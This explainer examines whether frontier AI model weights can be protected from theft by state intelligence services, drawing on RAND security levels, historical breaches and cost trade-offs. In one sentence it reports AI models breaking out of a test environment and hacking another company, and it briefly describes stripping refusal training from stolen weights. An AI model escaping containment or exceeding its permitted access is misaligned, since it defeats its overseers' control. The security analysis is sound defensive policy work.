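# Can the theft of frontier AI model weights be prevented? Security doomerism and the case for investing in protection

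## Model weights, the states that might steal them, and the term security doomer

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. A frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, can have a trillion or more, and they encode nearly all of the model's abilities. They are stored in ordinary computer files, so anyone who copies those files and has enough suitable chips can run the model without its maker's consent.

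AI developers, security specialists and policymakers disagree about whether anyone can keep model weights from a powerful state's intelligence services, and about how much to spend trying. People who think the task is hopeless or too expensive are half-jokingly called "security doomers". Their opponents mostly accept that the problem is hard, but they think that weights are easier to guard than most secrets, or that protection is worth paying for even if it sometimes fails.

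### What a thief would be copying

Training begins with random numbers, which engineers call parameters. The developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the model's predictions. The weights are the values of the parameters when training stops. A trillion parameters take up one terabyte at one byte each, or two terabytes at two bytes each. A terabyte fits on a portable drive, and a connection that carries one gigabit per second can send it in a little over two hours. A thief could therefore carry the file out in a pocket, but a defender who watches outgoing traffic has some chance of noticing a transfer that large.

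*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study from the American policy research organisation RAND, concentrates on weights because they embody large investments in data, algorithms and computing power. It gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, though these figures are already old. A rival who wants to reproduce such a model independently needs the same data, algorithms and computing power. A thief who has the weights needs only chips to run the model on and knowledge of its architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which an expert might be able to work out from the weights themselves. Running a model was already cheap at the time of the study, at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

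*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, compares stolen weights with stolen methods. Stolen weights give the thief a working model to run or train further immediately, without doing any research, while stolen methods let the thief build the next model if it has the chips, data and engineers to use them. The weights reveal some of the methods behind them, but a state that steals them does not gain everything the developer used to make the model.

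The developer also loses control over a stolen copy. Some of a commercial model's safeguards are separate from the weights, such as filters on questions and answers that run on the company's servers, or staff who close abusive accounts. A stolen copy lacks these. Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, because the model has been trained to refuse some requests. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that an adversary who holds the weights could remove these too and distribute the unconstrained model at scale. The usual method is to train the model a little further on examples in which it complies. The developer cannot prevent this, or recall or repair a copy that runs on someone else's machines.

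### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Whether model weights can be protected depends on who is trying to steal them. Most of the later debate uses terms from a 2024 RAND study. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to gain access to model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. It sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) to match. Each class includes the abilities of the classes before it, and each level includes the defences of the levels before it.

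| Attacker class | People and time | Budget for the operation | What the attacker starts with | Some of what the matching security level adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | SL1: standard commercial security tools, multifactor login |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools | SL2: weights kept only on servers, best industry practice throughout |
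| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; or, for the insider, legitimate access | SL3: restricted interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | SL4: hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
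| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The dispute over doomerism is mostly about the last row, OC5. An OC5 operation involves roughly 1,000 people, some with skills years ahead of anything public, who work for years with up to $1 billion and the standing resources of a state. Even the most capable states run only a handful of these at a time, but they can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. The term "state attacker" covers both, so a company could hold off most routine espionage and still be vulnerable to a state that prioritized stealing one particular model over almost everything else.

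The dollar figures also make the defender's position look somewhat stronger than it is. A state can reuse tools and access it has already paid for, so one more operation costs it much less than building the capability from nothing.

RAND defined the levels by which attackers a system can stop, and its wording is more tentative for the highest level. Systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers matched to their level, or most of them. A system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations", which still allows for some successful thefts.

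In 2024 RAND judged that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible", because off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and several of the measures on the SL5 list did not yet exist in usable form. Nevo and colleagues thought that developing and installing them might take about five years, and doubted that companies would do it unprompted. But they had left off the list any measure that required novel research or whose feasibility was unknown. Their claim was that internet-connected models could not yet be protected to this level, which is weaker than the claim that protection is impossible.

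The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, later published a proposal by researchers who worked on the 2024 study for a national sprint towards SL5, a level the proposal treats as not yet reached. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for running models, with strict partitions and one-way data links, that operators could build now from proven technologies. The design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. This does qualify the 2024 verdict, but such a facility is very different from a commercial service that millions of people query over the internet and that engineers update every week.

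All of this rests on expert opinion. Nobody has published a test of an SL5 system against an OC5 attacker, and the feasibility scores behind RAND's levels are rough averages of the interviewees' estimates. The interviewees agreed fairly well about the weaker attackers but much less about states. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others, who would now be called security doomers, thought no system could ever present a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation.

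### Two claims under one name

The term "security doomer" came a year later. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI the previous autumn, described starting to use it "in a somewhat joke-y way" in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, published on 11 March 2025. "Doomer" usually refers to people who expect AI itself to end in catastrophe. A security doomer is pessimistic about protecting AI systems from theft, but does not necessarily expect catastrophe.

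Brundage's definition joins two claims with an "or". The first is that nobody can protect AI systems from theft by sophisticated states. The second is that protecting them would slow AI research too much to be worth the effort. Someone can hold the second claim while believing that SL5 is achievable, because it concerns whether protection is worthwhile, not whether it is possible. Evidence against one claim does little to weaken the other. A working design for a secure data centre would be evidence against the first claim, but it would strengthen the second if researchers working there got half as much done.

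In practice, whether weights can be protected is hard to separate from what their owner will accept. A company could put its weights on a disk, disconnect the disk and lock it in a guarded vault. Even an OC5 attacker would have a hard time stealing them, but the model would be useless. People who say protection is impossible nearly always mean that it is impossible while the model stays useful, and how useful it has to stay depends partly on the owner. RAND's verdict carries the same condition, since it concerned models that interact with the internet.

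Brundage calls the doomers' view reasonable and concedes much of it. Brundage accepts that algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods companies use to build their models, will probably be too costly to protect in bulk, because a person can memorize one and pass it on in a sentence or two. The essay argues only that the industry can protect the weights of its most capable models and should sometimes do so.

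The claim that "the weights can be stolen" is also ambiguous about time. It may mean that no defence will hold for ever, or that theft is likely within the period when the model matters, say two years. Suppose, for illustration, that a state has a one-in-ten chance each year of stealing a given company's best model. The chance that the model is still safe after *n* years is then 0.9 to the power *n*, or 81% after two years and 35% after ten. Someone who says the model will eventually be stolen and someone who says it will probably stay safe until it is replaced could both be working from these numbers.

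The number of targets also matters. If five companies hold comparable models and each faces a one-in-ten annual risk of theft, the chance that none of them loses its weights in two years is 0.9 to the power ten, or about 35%. A state that would accept any of the five models would therefore probably get one, even though each model taken alone would probably be safe. This calculation treats the five risks as independent, which they probably are not, because companies share suppliers and software, and a tool that breaks into one company may work on others. RAND similarly warns that its feasibility scores describe a single operation, and that the likelihood of at least one success is higher with many attempts.

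Which sense matters depends on the harm a theft could do. For a commercial lead that would fade in two years anyway, an 81% chance of keeping it may be a decent return on the security budget. If the model could help its holder kill a great many people, one loss at any time might be too many. Brundage uses another standard, which doesn't require a guarantee: stealing the weights should cost so much more than recreating them that a rational thief would prefer to train its own model.

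### The public record

Few thefts of model weights are publicly known. According to RAND, by 2024 the weights of a leading model of the time had leaked irretrievably once for certain, and arguably twice. The first leak was of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, in March 2023, and the second was of a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Neither was a break-in of the kind described in RAND's upper classes. Meta had been giving LLaMA's weights to approved researchers when a copy appeared online. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the second leak and attributed it to an employee of a customer with early access. These cases show how weights can leak once a company shares them with outsiders, and that the company can't get them back. They provide almost no evidence about whether a state could steal weights from a company that was trying to protect them.

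The better-known surveys of the field do not report a state theft of model weights alongside these two leaks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, lists notable developments since January 2025. These include growing evidence that state-associated groups use AI tools in their cyber operations, but no theft of a model's weights. The omission is only weak evidence that no such theft occurred, because the list covers highlights rather than every incident.

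News searches for stolen weights in 2026 lead to a different kind of incident. In *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press in July that OpenAI's own AI models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company. The intrusion was serious, but O'Brien did not report that anyone had stolen a frontier model's weights.

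The lack of public reports is weak evidence that no theft has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner finds nothing missing. A state that had a rival's model would want to use it quietly. A company that discovered the theft might also prefer not to announce it; Brundage raises the case of a hack that the public never hears about, in which the company loses neither money nor reputation. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND adds that most campaigns by well-organised intruders last for years before anyone discovers them, so a theft in 2025 might well still be unknown in late 2026.

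The absence of any reported theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that some state already has a copy of a frontier model, and that such a theft would have stayed secret four times out of five. The absence of reports lowers that 20% to about 17%. These figures are invented, but anyone who expects thefts to stay secret should change their estimate only slightly when none are reported.

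The absence of reported thefts by states is what we would expect whether or not any had happened, so it supports neither the doomer's view that the thieves are skilful nor the optimist's view that security is good. The record is somewhat more informative about other attackers. A leaker who wants an audience posts the file in public, as happened with LLaMA, and a criminal gang has to advertise to find buyers. The lack of such cases among the leading closed models therefore probably means that few or none have occurred.

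Even proof that no state has stolen model weights would not show that theft can be prevented, because states may not have seriously tried. The most capable states mount only a handful of OC5 operations, and they may have had other priorities when models were less useful than they are now.

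## The case that a determined state will get the weights anyway

According to Bengio and colleagues, no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, so people who think a determined state will get them anyway argue from how state hackers work and what they have stolen elsewhere. They argue that even skilled defenders have to close every route to the weights and keep them all closed, while a thief needs only one open route on one day. Brundage concedes that attackers have this advantage.

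### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or methods for getting at model weights, in nine categories. RAND included a method if it found a real case, or if experts thought the method likely or vouched for cases that were never made public. Most of the cases come from outside AI.

| Category | Number of methods | One real case |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Spies used four zero-days (flaws unknown to the vendor) against the iPhones of staff at Kaspersky, a security company |
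| Stealing passwords and other credentials | 4 | An intruder got into Uber in 2022 by sending deceptive messages to staff |
| Undermining the access controls themselves | 4 | The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold weakened cipher machines to other governments |
| Going round the main defences | 3 | Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of internal data in 2023 through one badly configured access token |
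| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Researchers extracted one component of several OpenAI models by sending ordinary queries |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | ESET, a security company, identified 17 families of malware that used USB devices to reach disconnected networks |
| Physical access | 7 | Thieves posing as overnight cleaners installed keystroke recorders at a London bank |
| Supply chain | 3 | Hackers hid a back door in software updates from SolarWinds, an American company |
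| Human intelligence | 5 | Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow and said he did it for money |

RAND warns that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. A company could hire an excellent software-security team and still lose its weights to someone who bribes a technician. Forgotten copies are a particular danger, because the security team may not know about the intermediate versions that training leaves behind or the temporary copies that researchers make. RAND's interviewees also worried about "break glass" access, the emergency permissions that let certain administrators or lawyers reach encrypted material when the normal route fails. A thief who takes over one of those accounts may get past several defences at once.

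The experts scored each method from 1 to 5 for how likely a single operation using it is to succeed, where 5 means a chance above 80%. They gave OC5 attackers a 5 for social engineering (tricking staff), for finding less secure copies and for all five kinds of human intelligence. They gave only a 2, meaning a 20 to 40% chance, for planting a weakness in an access-control product.

These scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with SL1 protection, and they count an attempt as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. They therefore support the doomers less strongly than they appear to. If a theft took five steps and each had an 80% chance of success, it would succeed about a third of the time (0.8 to the power 5 is 0.33), even against ordinary defences. The real figure would probably be higher, because a well-resourced attacker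 can try another method when a step fails.

### What a state brings to the job

Anyone with money can buy a zero-day, and RAND gives market prices between $10,000 and $2.5 million. It cites an earlier RAND study in which the median zero-day went undetected by outsiders for five years after a developer of hacking tools discovered it. States can also get zero-days in bulk. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who led the later RAND study, describes a Chinese regulation that requires any researcher or organisation with a presence in the country to report software flaws to the government. He says the government gives the flaws to its offensive hackers and punishes people who share them with almost anyone else. A capable attacker can also break into the channels researchers use to report flaws to vendors and read new reports as they arrive.

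The number of zero-days an attacker has changes which defences work. Monitoring software and a second barrier may be enough against an attacker with two, but RAND argues that one with fifty can break both.

Once a state has paid for a hacking tool, the main limit on reusing it is that each use gives defenders a chance to notice the tool and fix the flaw it exploits. States therefore have a reason to save their best tools for the targets they care about most, which may well include a frontier model.

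A state may have some methods that defenders don't know about. RAND's example is differential cryptanalysis, a technique that could break most ciphers of its day. Academics published it in the late 1980s, but IBM had found it by 1974, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) already knew of it then. A company that checked its defences against every published attack would have missed this one for well over a decade.

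The SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, combined several of these advantages. The hackers, probably from a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service, put a back door into updates that 18,000 organisations installed. They then chose more than 200 of these for closer attention, including Microsoft, the Pentagon and the security company FireEye, and controlled each intrusion by hand. Many of the victims had good security teams, but all had trusted the same supplier. By Nevo's account the hackers had about 14 months before anyone noticed, while copying a model over a fast connection takes only a couple of hours.

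### Four precedents

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) held security clearance applications, which list applicants' debts, relationships and foreign contacts. According to Identity Week's *OPM slammed in Congressional report on biometric leak*, attackers first entered its systems in July 2012, and the breach exposed personal data on almost 22 million people. RAND attributes the breach to a group based in China that used a credential stolen from a subcontractor.

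The OPM breach is the doomers' best-known example and one of their weaker ones. After a year-long investigation, the House Oversight Committee concluded in *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) that basic, required controls and quicker use of newer tools could have delayed the theft, perhaps prevented it, or limited the damage (passage reproduced in FedSmith's *New Report Details the Extent of Damage Done by OPM Data Breaches*, 2016). OPM's inspector general had warned about the problem for years. The case is good evidence that a state will go after valuable, poorly protected files, but it provides little evidence about well-protected ones.

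The F-35, an American fighter aircraft, cost more than $50 billion to develop, and many companies had to hold parts of its designs in order to build it. Chinese hackers got into some of the less secure contractors, used that access to reach others, and took many of the plans. Chinese engineers appear to have used some of these in a similar aircraft. The American government had strong reasons to protect the designs, but securing its own computers was not enough. An AI company that gives its weights to cloud providers and business partners has the same difficulty, though it can choose to have fewer partners than an aircraft programme needs.

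American intelligence agencies have lost their own hacking tools more than once. In spring 2016, an employee stole at least 180 gigabytes of data, and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes, from the CIA unit that built its hacking tools, according to the agency's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report*. The CIA found out about a year later, when WikiLeaks began to publish the material under the name "Vault 7". TechTarget reported that the system did not monitor its users' activity. FCW's *Lax cybersecurity at CIA unit led to Vault 7 leaks* (2020) reports that staff shared administrator passwords and could use thumb drives without restriction. Schneier's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools* quotes a press report that the loss made the agency shut down some intelligence operations.

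Vault 7 weakens the common reassurance that an owner who understands theft will guard against it. The CIA unit's job was to steal secrets, yet it kept its own hacking tools on a network where one employee could copy them unnoticed. Because the thief was an insider, the case is not an example of a foreign state breaking in.

RAND reports that Chinese groups obtained NSA exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) several times, years before the public knew of them. One group used an exploit called EpMe for at least four years before anyone found out. Another NSA exploit, EternalBlue, became public in 2017, and attackers soon used it in WannaCry, a program that infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. An exploit is small, and its owner has to run it on other people's machines, where they may capture a copy. A company, by contrast, can let people query its model without sending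 them the weights.

Iran took security seriously at Natanz, its uranium enrichment plant, and kept the control systems off the internet. The United States and Israel still got a program called Stuxnet into those systems and damaged the centrifuges. Stuxnet used at least four zero-days. Yahoo News, which RAND cites, reported that the operation set up front companies to get a single mechanic into the plant with a USB device, and that the attackers first compromised five of the plant's suppliers. The attack reportedly cost around a billion dollars, the budget RAND gives for an OC5 operation.

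Stuxnet, a top-priority operation, beat Iranian defences that were much stronger than OPM's. But it was sabotage, so the attackers had to get a small program in, not terabytes of data out. Disconnected networks do leak in both directions. One expert told RAND that unintended communication with the internet happens about 300 times a year on the classified networks that test for it. Still, an accidental connection that lasts a few minutes is more useful for sending in instructions or stealing a password than for copying out a whole model.

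### How far the pessimists go

RAND does not say how many of its interviewees thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The interviewees broadly agreed about ordinary digital attacks, but their opinions varied more on physical access, suppliers, human intelligence and access to zero-days at scale. States use these methods, and academics seldom study them. The pessimists may know of classified cases that would settle the matter, as may the experts who thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker.

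More than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society contributed to *AI Security Priorities*. They ranked a national strategy to deter states from theft and sabotage as the most important need in AI security, above every technical defence. This fits the pessimistic view, although someone who trusts technical defences may still want states to be deterred from attacking.

Words like "impossible" and "state-proof" leave unclear how much failure each side would accept. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, defined "state-proof" in an online exchange with jbash, a commenter who had worked in formal security. Greenblatt meant that a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would have an 80 to 90% chance of failing over two years. "Top-priority" meant one of China's three highest-priority cyberattacks that year. Greenblatt thought RAND's SL5 roughly matched this standard,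 and that developers might need something stronger soon afterwards.

According to jbash, no security is state-proof. At first jbash took "top priority" to mean a priority for the whole Chinese state, as important as its own survival, and said 80% protection against that was impossible unless nobody created the model. After Greenblatt pointed to RAND's definition of OC5, jbash still thought it unreasonable to expect two years of protection for a file in use.

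According to jbash, schemes with numbered levels tend to treat security as enforcing a policy, but nobody knows how to write a policy that covers everything a spy might do, so even perfect enforcement leaves gaps. In jbash's opinion, RAND's measures also don't cover some standard spying techniques. jbash further argued that no company would adopt the required isolation and control of suppliers. In jbash's experience, clients who heard what a given level of assurance required would refuse, install something much weaker and call it equivalent.

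Greenblatt and jbash disagree less than their language suggests. An 80% chance of safety over two years means a risk of about 11% a year, and a 90% chance means about 5% a year. Greenblatt's definition of success includes a real chance of theft, while jbash's denial that anyone could reach 80% still allows that a model could be more likely than not to stay safe. Neither derived a figure from data. jbash's third reason is a prediction about what companies will pay for, and it could be correct even if the SL5 measures would work.

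### Repeated attempts and layers of defence

A state that fails once can try again, and the risk compounds over attempts as it does over years. If each of *n* attempts succeeds with probability *p*, and the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt to steal the weights has a 5% chance of success, a state that makes twenty independent attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^20). To meet Greenblatt's 80% standard over twenty attempts, the defender has to keep the chance of success per attempt to about 1.1%, and to meet the 90% standard, about 0.5%.

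Defenders can make a similar calculation. RAND's SL5 requires eight independent layers, counting a layer as independent if its designers believe it would hold even after an attacker had completely defeated all the others. If an attacker breaches each layer half the time, the chance of getting through all eight in one attempt is 0.5^8, or about 0.4%.

That result depends on the layers having nothing in common. If there is also a 5% chance that one shared flaw opens all eight, the chance of a breach rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.004, or about 5.4%, nearly fourteen times as high. Such a flaw could be an emergency account that every layer trusts or a fault in a chip that every layer runs on. Another eight layers would lower the chance of a breach only to about 5%. A defender who already has several layers gains more by looking for what they share than by adding more.

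Independence is also doubtful in the attackers' calculation, because twenty attempts on one company are all made against the same building, software and staff. Suppose ten companies look alike from outside. A certain state can't break into nine of them, but the tenth has a weakness that gives the state a 50% chance on each attempt. An observer who can't tell the companies apart should give the first attempt on any one of them a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one of twenty attempts on that company succeeds is about 10%, far below the 64% for independent attempts, because repeated failure usually means that the company has no usable weakness.

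Learning from failed attempts can raise or lower the figure. An attacker who fails may still learn the layout of the network, which makes the next attempt easier, but a defender who notices the failure can repair the flaw and look for the intruder elsewhere. The number of attempts is also uncertain. Twenty OC4 operations against one AI company are plausible, but OC5 operations are so rare that twenty against one company within two years would be extraordinary.

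The two calculations can be combined by keeping the eight layers and twenty attempts and assuming that the shared flaw is either present throughout or absent throughout. If it is absent, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 7.5%. A 5% chance that the flaw is present raises this to about 12%, which leaves an 88% chance of safety and meets Greenblatt's standard. A 30% chance raises it to about 35%, which is too high to meet the standard. Someone like jbash who expects shared flaws to be common can therefore agree on every other number here with someone who expects them to be rare, and still reach the opposite conclusion.

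Nobody has measured the chance of a shared flaw in a system that guards model weights. Testers can look for one, but finding none gives limited reassurance against an opponent with more people and unpublished methods. The layered calculation also leaves out detection, which helps the defender. It assumes that each layer either holds or fails unnoticed. If a breach of the third layer sets off an alarm and staff cut the connection, it no longer matters much whether the other five would have held.

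### From past break-ins to this file

Nevo says that most American national security agencies have failed to prevent breaches, and RAND's examples of victims include Google, Microsoft and American nuclear power plants. Great powers have broken into a wide range of targets, but this doesn't prove that they can steal any file they want.

Concluding that a determined state will get the weights anyway requires knowing how often such thefts succeed, and a list of successes doesn't show that. Journalists and congressional committees investigate break-ins that worked, but hardly anyone publishes accounts of foreign services' failed attempts. For example, RAND cites a report that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, but gives no figure for how many achieved their aim. States also choose their targets, and often take a weakly guarded file that serves their purpose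 over a strongly guarded one.

The list also leaves out undiscovered thefts, which skews it in the other direction. Both kinds of missing case may be numerous, so any success rate is less certain, but the true rate isn't necessarily lower than it looks.

"Breached" also covers very different events. Someone who reads an official's email has breached an agency, even if its most closely guarded files are untouched. The same distinction applies to certificate authorities, companies that use digital signatures to vouch for the identity of websites. Brundage mentions their private keys as secrets that would be worth billions to a thief and that their owners routinely protect. RAND lists break-ins at two of these companies in 2011, Comodo and DigiNotar. At Comodo, the intruder got in through a reseller's account and issued false certificates without taking the company's key. Similarly, a hacker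 inside an AI company might misuse a model for months and never obtain its weights.

The data stolen in the precedents also differed from model weights. Someone with a subcontractor's credential could reach OPM's records, the F-35 designs were spread across many companies, and the NSA's exploits were small programs that ran on enemy computers. Brundage observes that attackers typically exploit faulty software or trick people, and seldom have to get into anything like a deep vault with one safe at the bottom. Few people need to read a model's weights directly, and the file is large, which slows a transfer, though *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) shows that a thief could speed it up by compressing the file.

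Vault 7 is a partial exception. The upper estimate of the data stolen, 34 terabytes, is many times the size of a trillion-parameter model, so large size doesn't protect data on a system that nobody monitors. Unlike an archive, weights also have to be loaded on many machines when a company serves millions of users, and all of those machines need protection.

The precedents are strong evidence that a determined state will beat ordinary corporate security, and Natanz suggests that it can sometimes beat much stronger defenses. But none of them involved taking a very large file from a system with anything like the SL5 measures, so they can't show whether such a theft would succeed.

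A doomer can fairly reply that the negligence in these cases is evidence for their view. CIA investigators quoted by FCW admitted that the agency had moved "too slowly to put in place the safeguards that we knew were necessary". It had already seen other agencies suffer breaches. If an intelligence service failed to install known protections, an AI company racing its competitors may do the same, as jbash expects. Theft would then be likely even if companies had the means to prevent it, because they would not accept the cost and inconvenience.

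## The case that strong protection costs too much, and who would pay

A company that knows how to protect its weights may still decide not to. Some security doomers think that would be the right decision, because the delay to its research would outweigh the benefit of protection. Security staff and equipment also cost money, but Brundage thinks the loss of speed is the bigger drawback.

### How security slows research

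The simplest precaution is to give fewer people access to the weights, but those who lose access then find it harder to contribute. The experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 study disagreed about how many people could have access. As a rough illustration of why the number matters, suppose a foreign service has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of recruiting or coercing each person with access. Its chance of getting at least one of them is about 2% a year if 20 people have access, and about 39% if 500 do.

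A company can reduce this risk without excluding 480 people by requiring two people to approve any transfer of the weights, so that a spy needs two recruits. On the same assumptions, the chance of recruiting two or more out of 500 is about 9%. The real figure would probably be higher, because the first recruit can help to find the second. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) includes dual approval for critical operations on the most sensitive models. It is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that brings together AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists.

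Companies can also divide research into compartments, so that people learn only what their own task requires. A spy then learns less, but so do colleagues who might have spotted a mistake or combined two ideas. Even Thiergart (2025), a Task Force leader whose job is to make SL5 possible, warned in the talk *Security* that compartments as strict as those in secret American government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs". But compartments mainly protect methods, so a company that concentrates on protecting its weights can manage with fewer.

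The United States normally grants security clearances only to citizens. Brundage thinks requiring clearances for everyone at the leading American AI companies is unworkable, because many of their critical staff are not citizens. Thiergart agrees and adds that the clearance process is too slow for the industry. The evidence on how many staff are not citizens is poor. Thiergart's estimates are informal, and the one figure in the talk is a guess at how many of one company's technical staff are East Asian, which doesn't measure citizenship.

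The draft standard replaces clearances with five tiers of private vetting, with stricter checks and monitoring for people who have more access. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5 or whether companies will need the government's help. That help might come with the government's citizenship rules.

Isolated networks slow daily work. Under the draft standard, developers work on a network with no outside connections. Only systems inside the network's weight enclaves can directly access the protected weights, and these systems run only code that has passed testing and carries an approved digital signature. An engineer with a new idea for training the model therefore has to wait for the code to be tested and signed before trying it in an enclave. Researchers can run some experiments elsewhere on the isolated network.

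A company could isolate its network without moving all its staff. Thiergart said in 2025 that it would be extremely hard to get the best engineers to live beside a data centre in the desert. The 2026 draft lets offices in cities such as San Francisco join the isolated network through encrypted links if they meet the same physical security rules. Serving customers is harder, and in the 2025 talk Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could keep running models for users at SL5 at all.

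Strong protection may make it impossible to train one model at several sites. In the usual method, each site processes different data, and the sites regularly combine their adjustments to the weights. Every weight has its own adjustment, so a full exchange is about as large as the model, and a limit on outgoing data that would stop a thief would also stop the exchange. The draft standard confines each enclave to one building and requires encrypted physical media for any transfer above the limit. It offers one speculative workaround, carrying the adjustments between sites once a day. The rule would not hinder a company whose training fits in one data centre.

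### A lead of a few months

In March 2025 Brundage judged that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main area of competition. A company that slows down alone gradually gives up that lead. If it is *L* months ahead and security slows it by a fraction *s* while its rival keeps the old pace, the lead lasts

*L* / *s* months.

A company with a three-month lead would lose it in six months if security halved its speed, but would keep it for two and a half years if the slowdown were 10%. Brundage calls a slowdown of around 50% untenable, but says that most security measures have much smaller effects. The problem is adopting them all at once. Researchers who find the rules unbearable may also leave for a competitor and take their knowledge of the company's methods. Companies therefore tighten security gradually, as far as they think they can tolerate, which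 Brundage expects to be too little against sophisticated states.

Brundage calls the cost of some extreme measures "potentially infinite" because they could destroy the advantage they are meant to protect. If the measures make a company fall far enough behind its competitors, its weights will no longer be at the frontier.

The best-known estimate of the financial cost comes from Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the research group Palisade and used to work on security at Anthropic. In a February 2024 talk, he guessed that security against the most capable states would take about a third of an AI company or division's budget. A rival with the same budget that spent nothing on such security would then have 50% more for research.

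Ladish warned that the guess was not well calibrated, and gave no breakdown. The guess is also hard to reconcile with Brundage's opinion that direct spending matters less than delay. It is nearly three years old, and the share may have fallen since, because some costs, such as guards and vetting, do not rise in proportion to a company's spending on chips. Neither Ladish's figure of a third nor Thiergart's word "prohibitive" is based on measurement. A company could get better evidence by putting one research team under stricter controls and comparing its output with that of a similar team.

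### Who bears the loss from a theft

A company that decides how much security to buy has reason to count only its own losses. Suppose the company with the three-month lead faces a 10% chance each year of a theft that would wipe out the whole lead. Its expected loss is 0.3 months a year. A 2.5% slowdown would also lose it 0.3 months a year (12 × 0.025 = 0.3). If the company cares only about its lead, it should refuse any protection that slows it by more than 2.5%, even protection that removes the risk.

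Suppose the theft would also do other people nine times as much harm as it does the company. Counting everyone's losses, protection is then worth a slowdown of up to 25%. Any measure that causes a slowdown of between 2.5% and 25% would benefit society as a whole but leave the company worse off. These numbers are invented, and the harm to others might be close to zero for an ordinary commercial model and vastly more than nine times the company's loss for one that could help make biological weapons. The company's own loss may also be smaller than assumed, since the public may never hear of the theft.

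*AI Security Priorities* describes the same gap, in which each extra layer of protection costs much more than the one before, while the benefits to national security are spread across society. Ladish calls it a "tragedy of the commons", because companies that spend heavily on security are at a disadvantage to those that don't. Ladish expected commercial incentives to get companies to SL3, and perhaps some to SL4, but not to SL5.

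*AI Security Priorities* similarly estimates that private investment could achieve SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three, while SL5 would take at least five years and require active support from national security agencies. Three of the contributors work for Irregular, a company that sells security services to AI developers, and they disclose that the partnerships they recommend could expand its market. RAND asked independent reviewers to look for such bias. The disclosure is a reason to be cautious about the time estimates, but the argument about incentives doesn't depend on them.

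A doomer can accept the incentive gap and still oppose the spending, because delay can also harm people outside the company. For instance, a hostile state could take the lead while a more careful developer waits for its code to pass inspection. Someone who expects that outcome will think the 25% in the example is far too high. Whether companies underinvest in security therefore depends on whether a theft or a delay would do more damage to everyone else, and neither side has good figures for this.

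### Ways to reduce or share the cost

Brundage mainly replies that only a few models need this treatment. A company could decide how much convenience to give up based on how sensitive each model is, and leave the rest under normal security. The draft SL5 standard similarly lets each company decide which capabilities make a model dangerous enough to need full protection. This reduces the burden, but perhaps by less than it seems, because the most capable model is often the one researchers most want to use.

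Thiergart and colleagues consider a company close to fully automating AI research, which they expect to earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. Cutting customers off from that model would then cost the company less than it does now. But slowing research would cost it more, because research would be its most valuable activity.

Companies also need many of the same tools, and each has little reason to pay for research that its competitors can use. Brundage proposes public or philanthropic funding for two of them. One is confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted except inside the chip processing it. According to Brundage, the versions available in early 2025 could not handle full-sized commercial models, and nobody had tested them enough against serious attackers. The other is a set of free, well-documented designs that let employees query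 a model and train it further without receiving its weights. Brundage also suggests tax credits to get chip companies to work faster.

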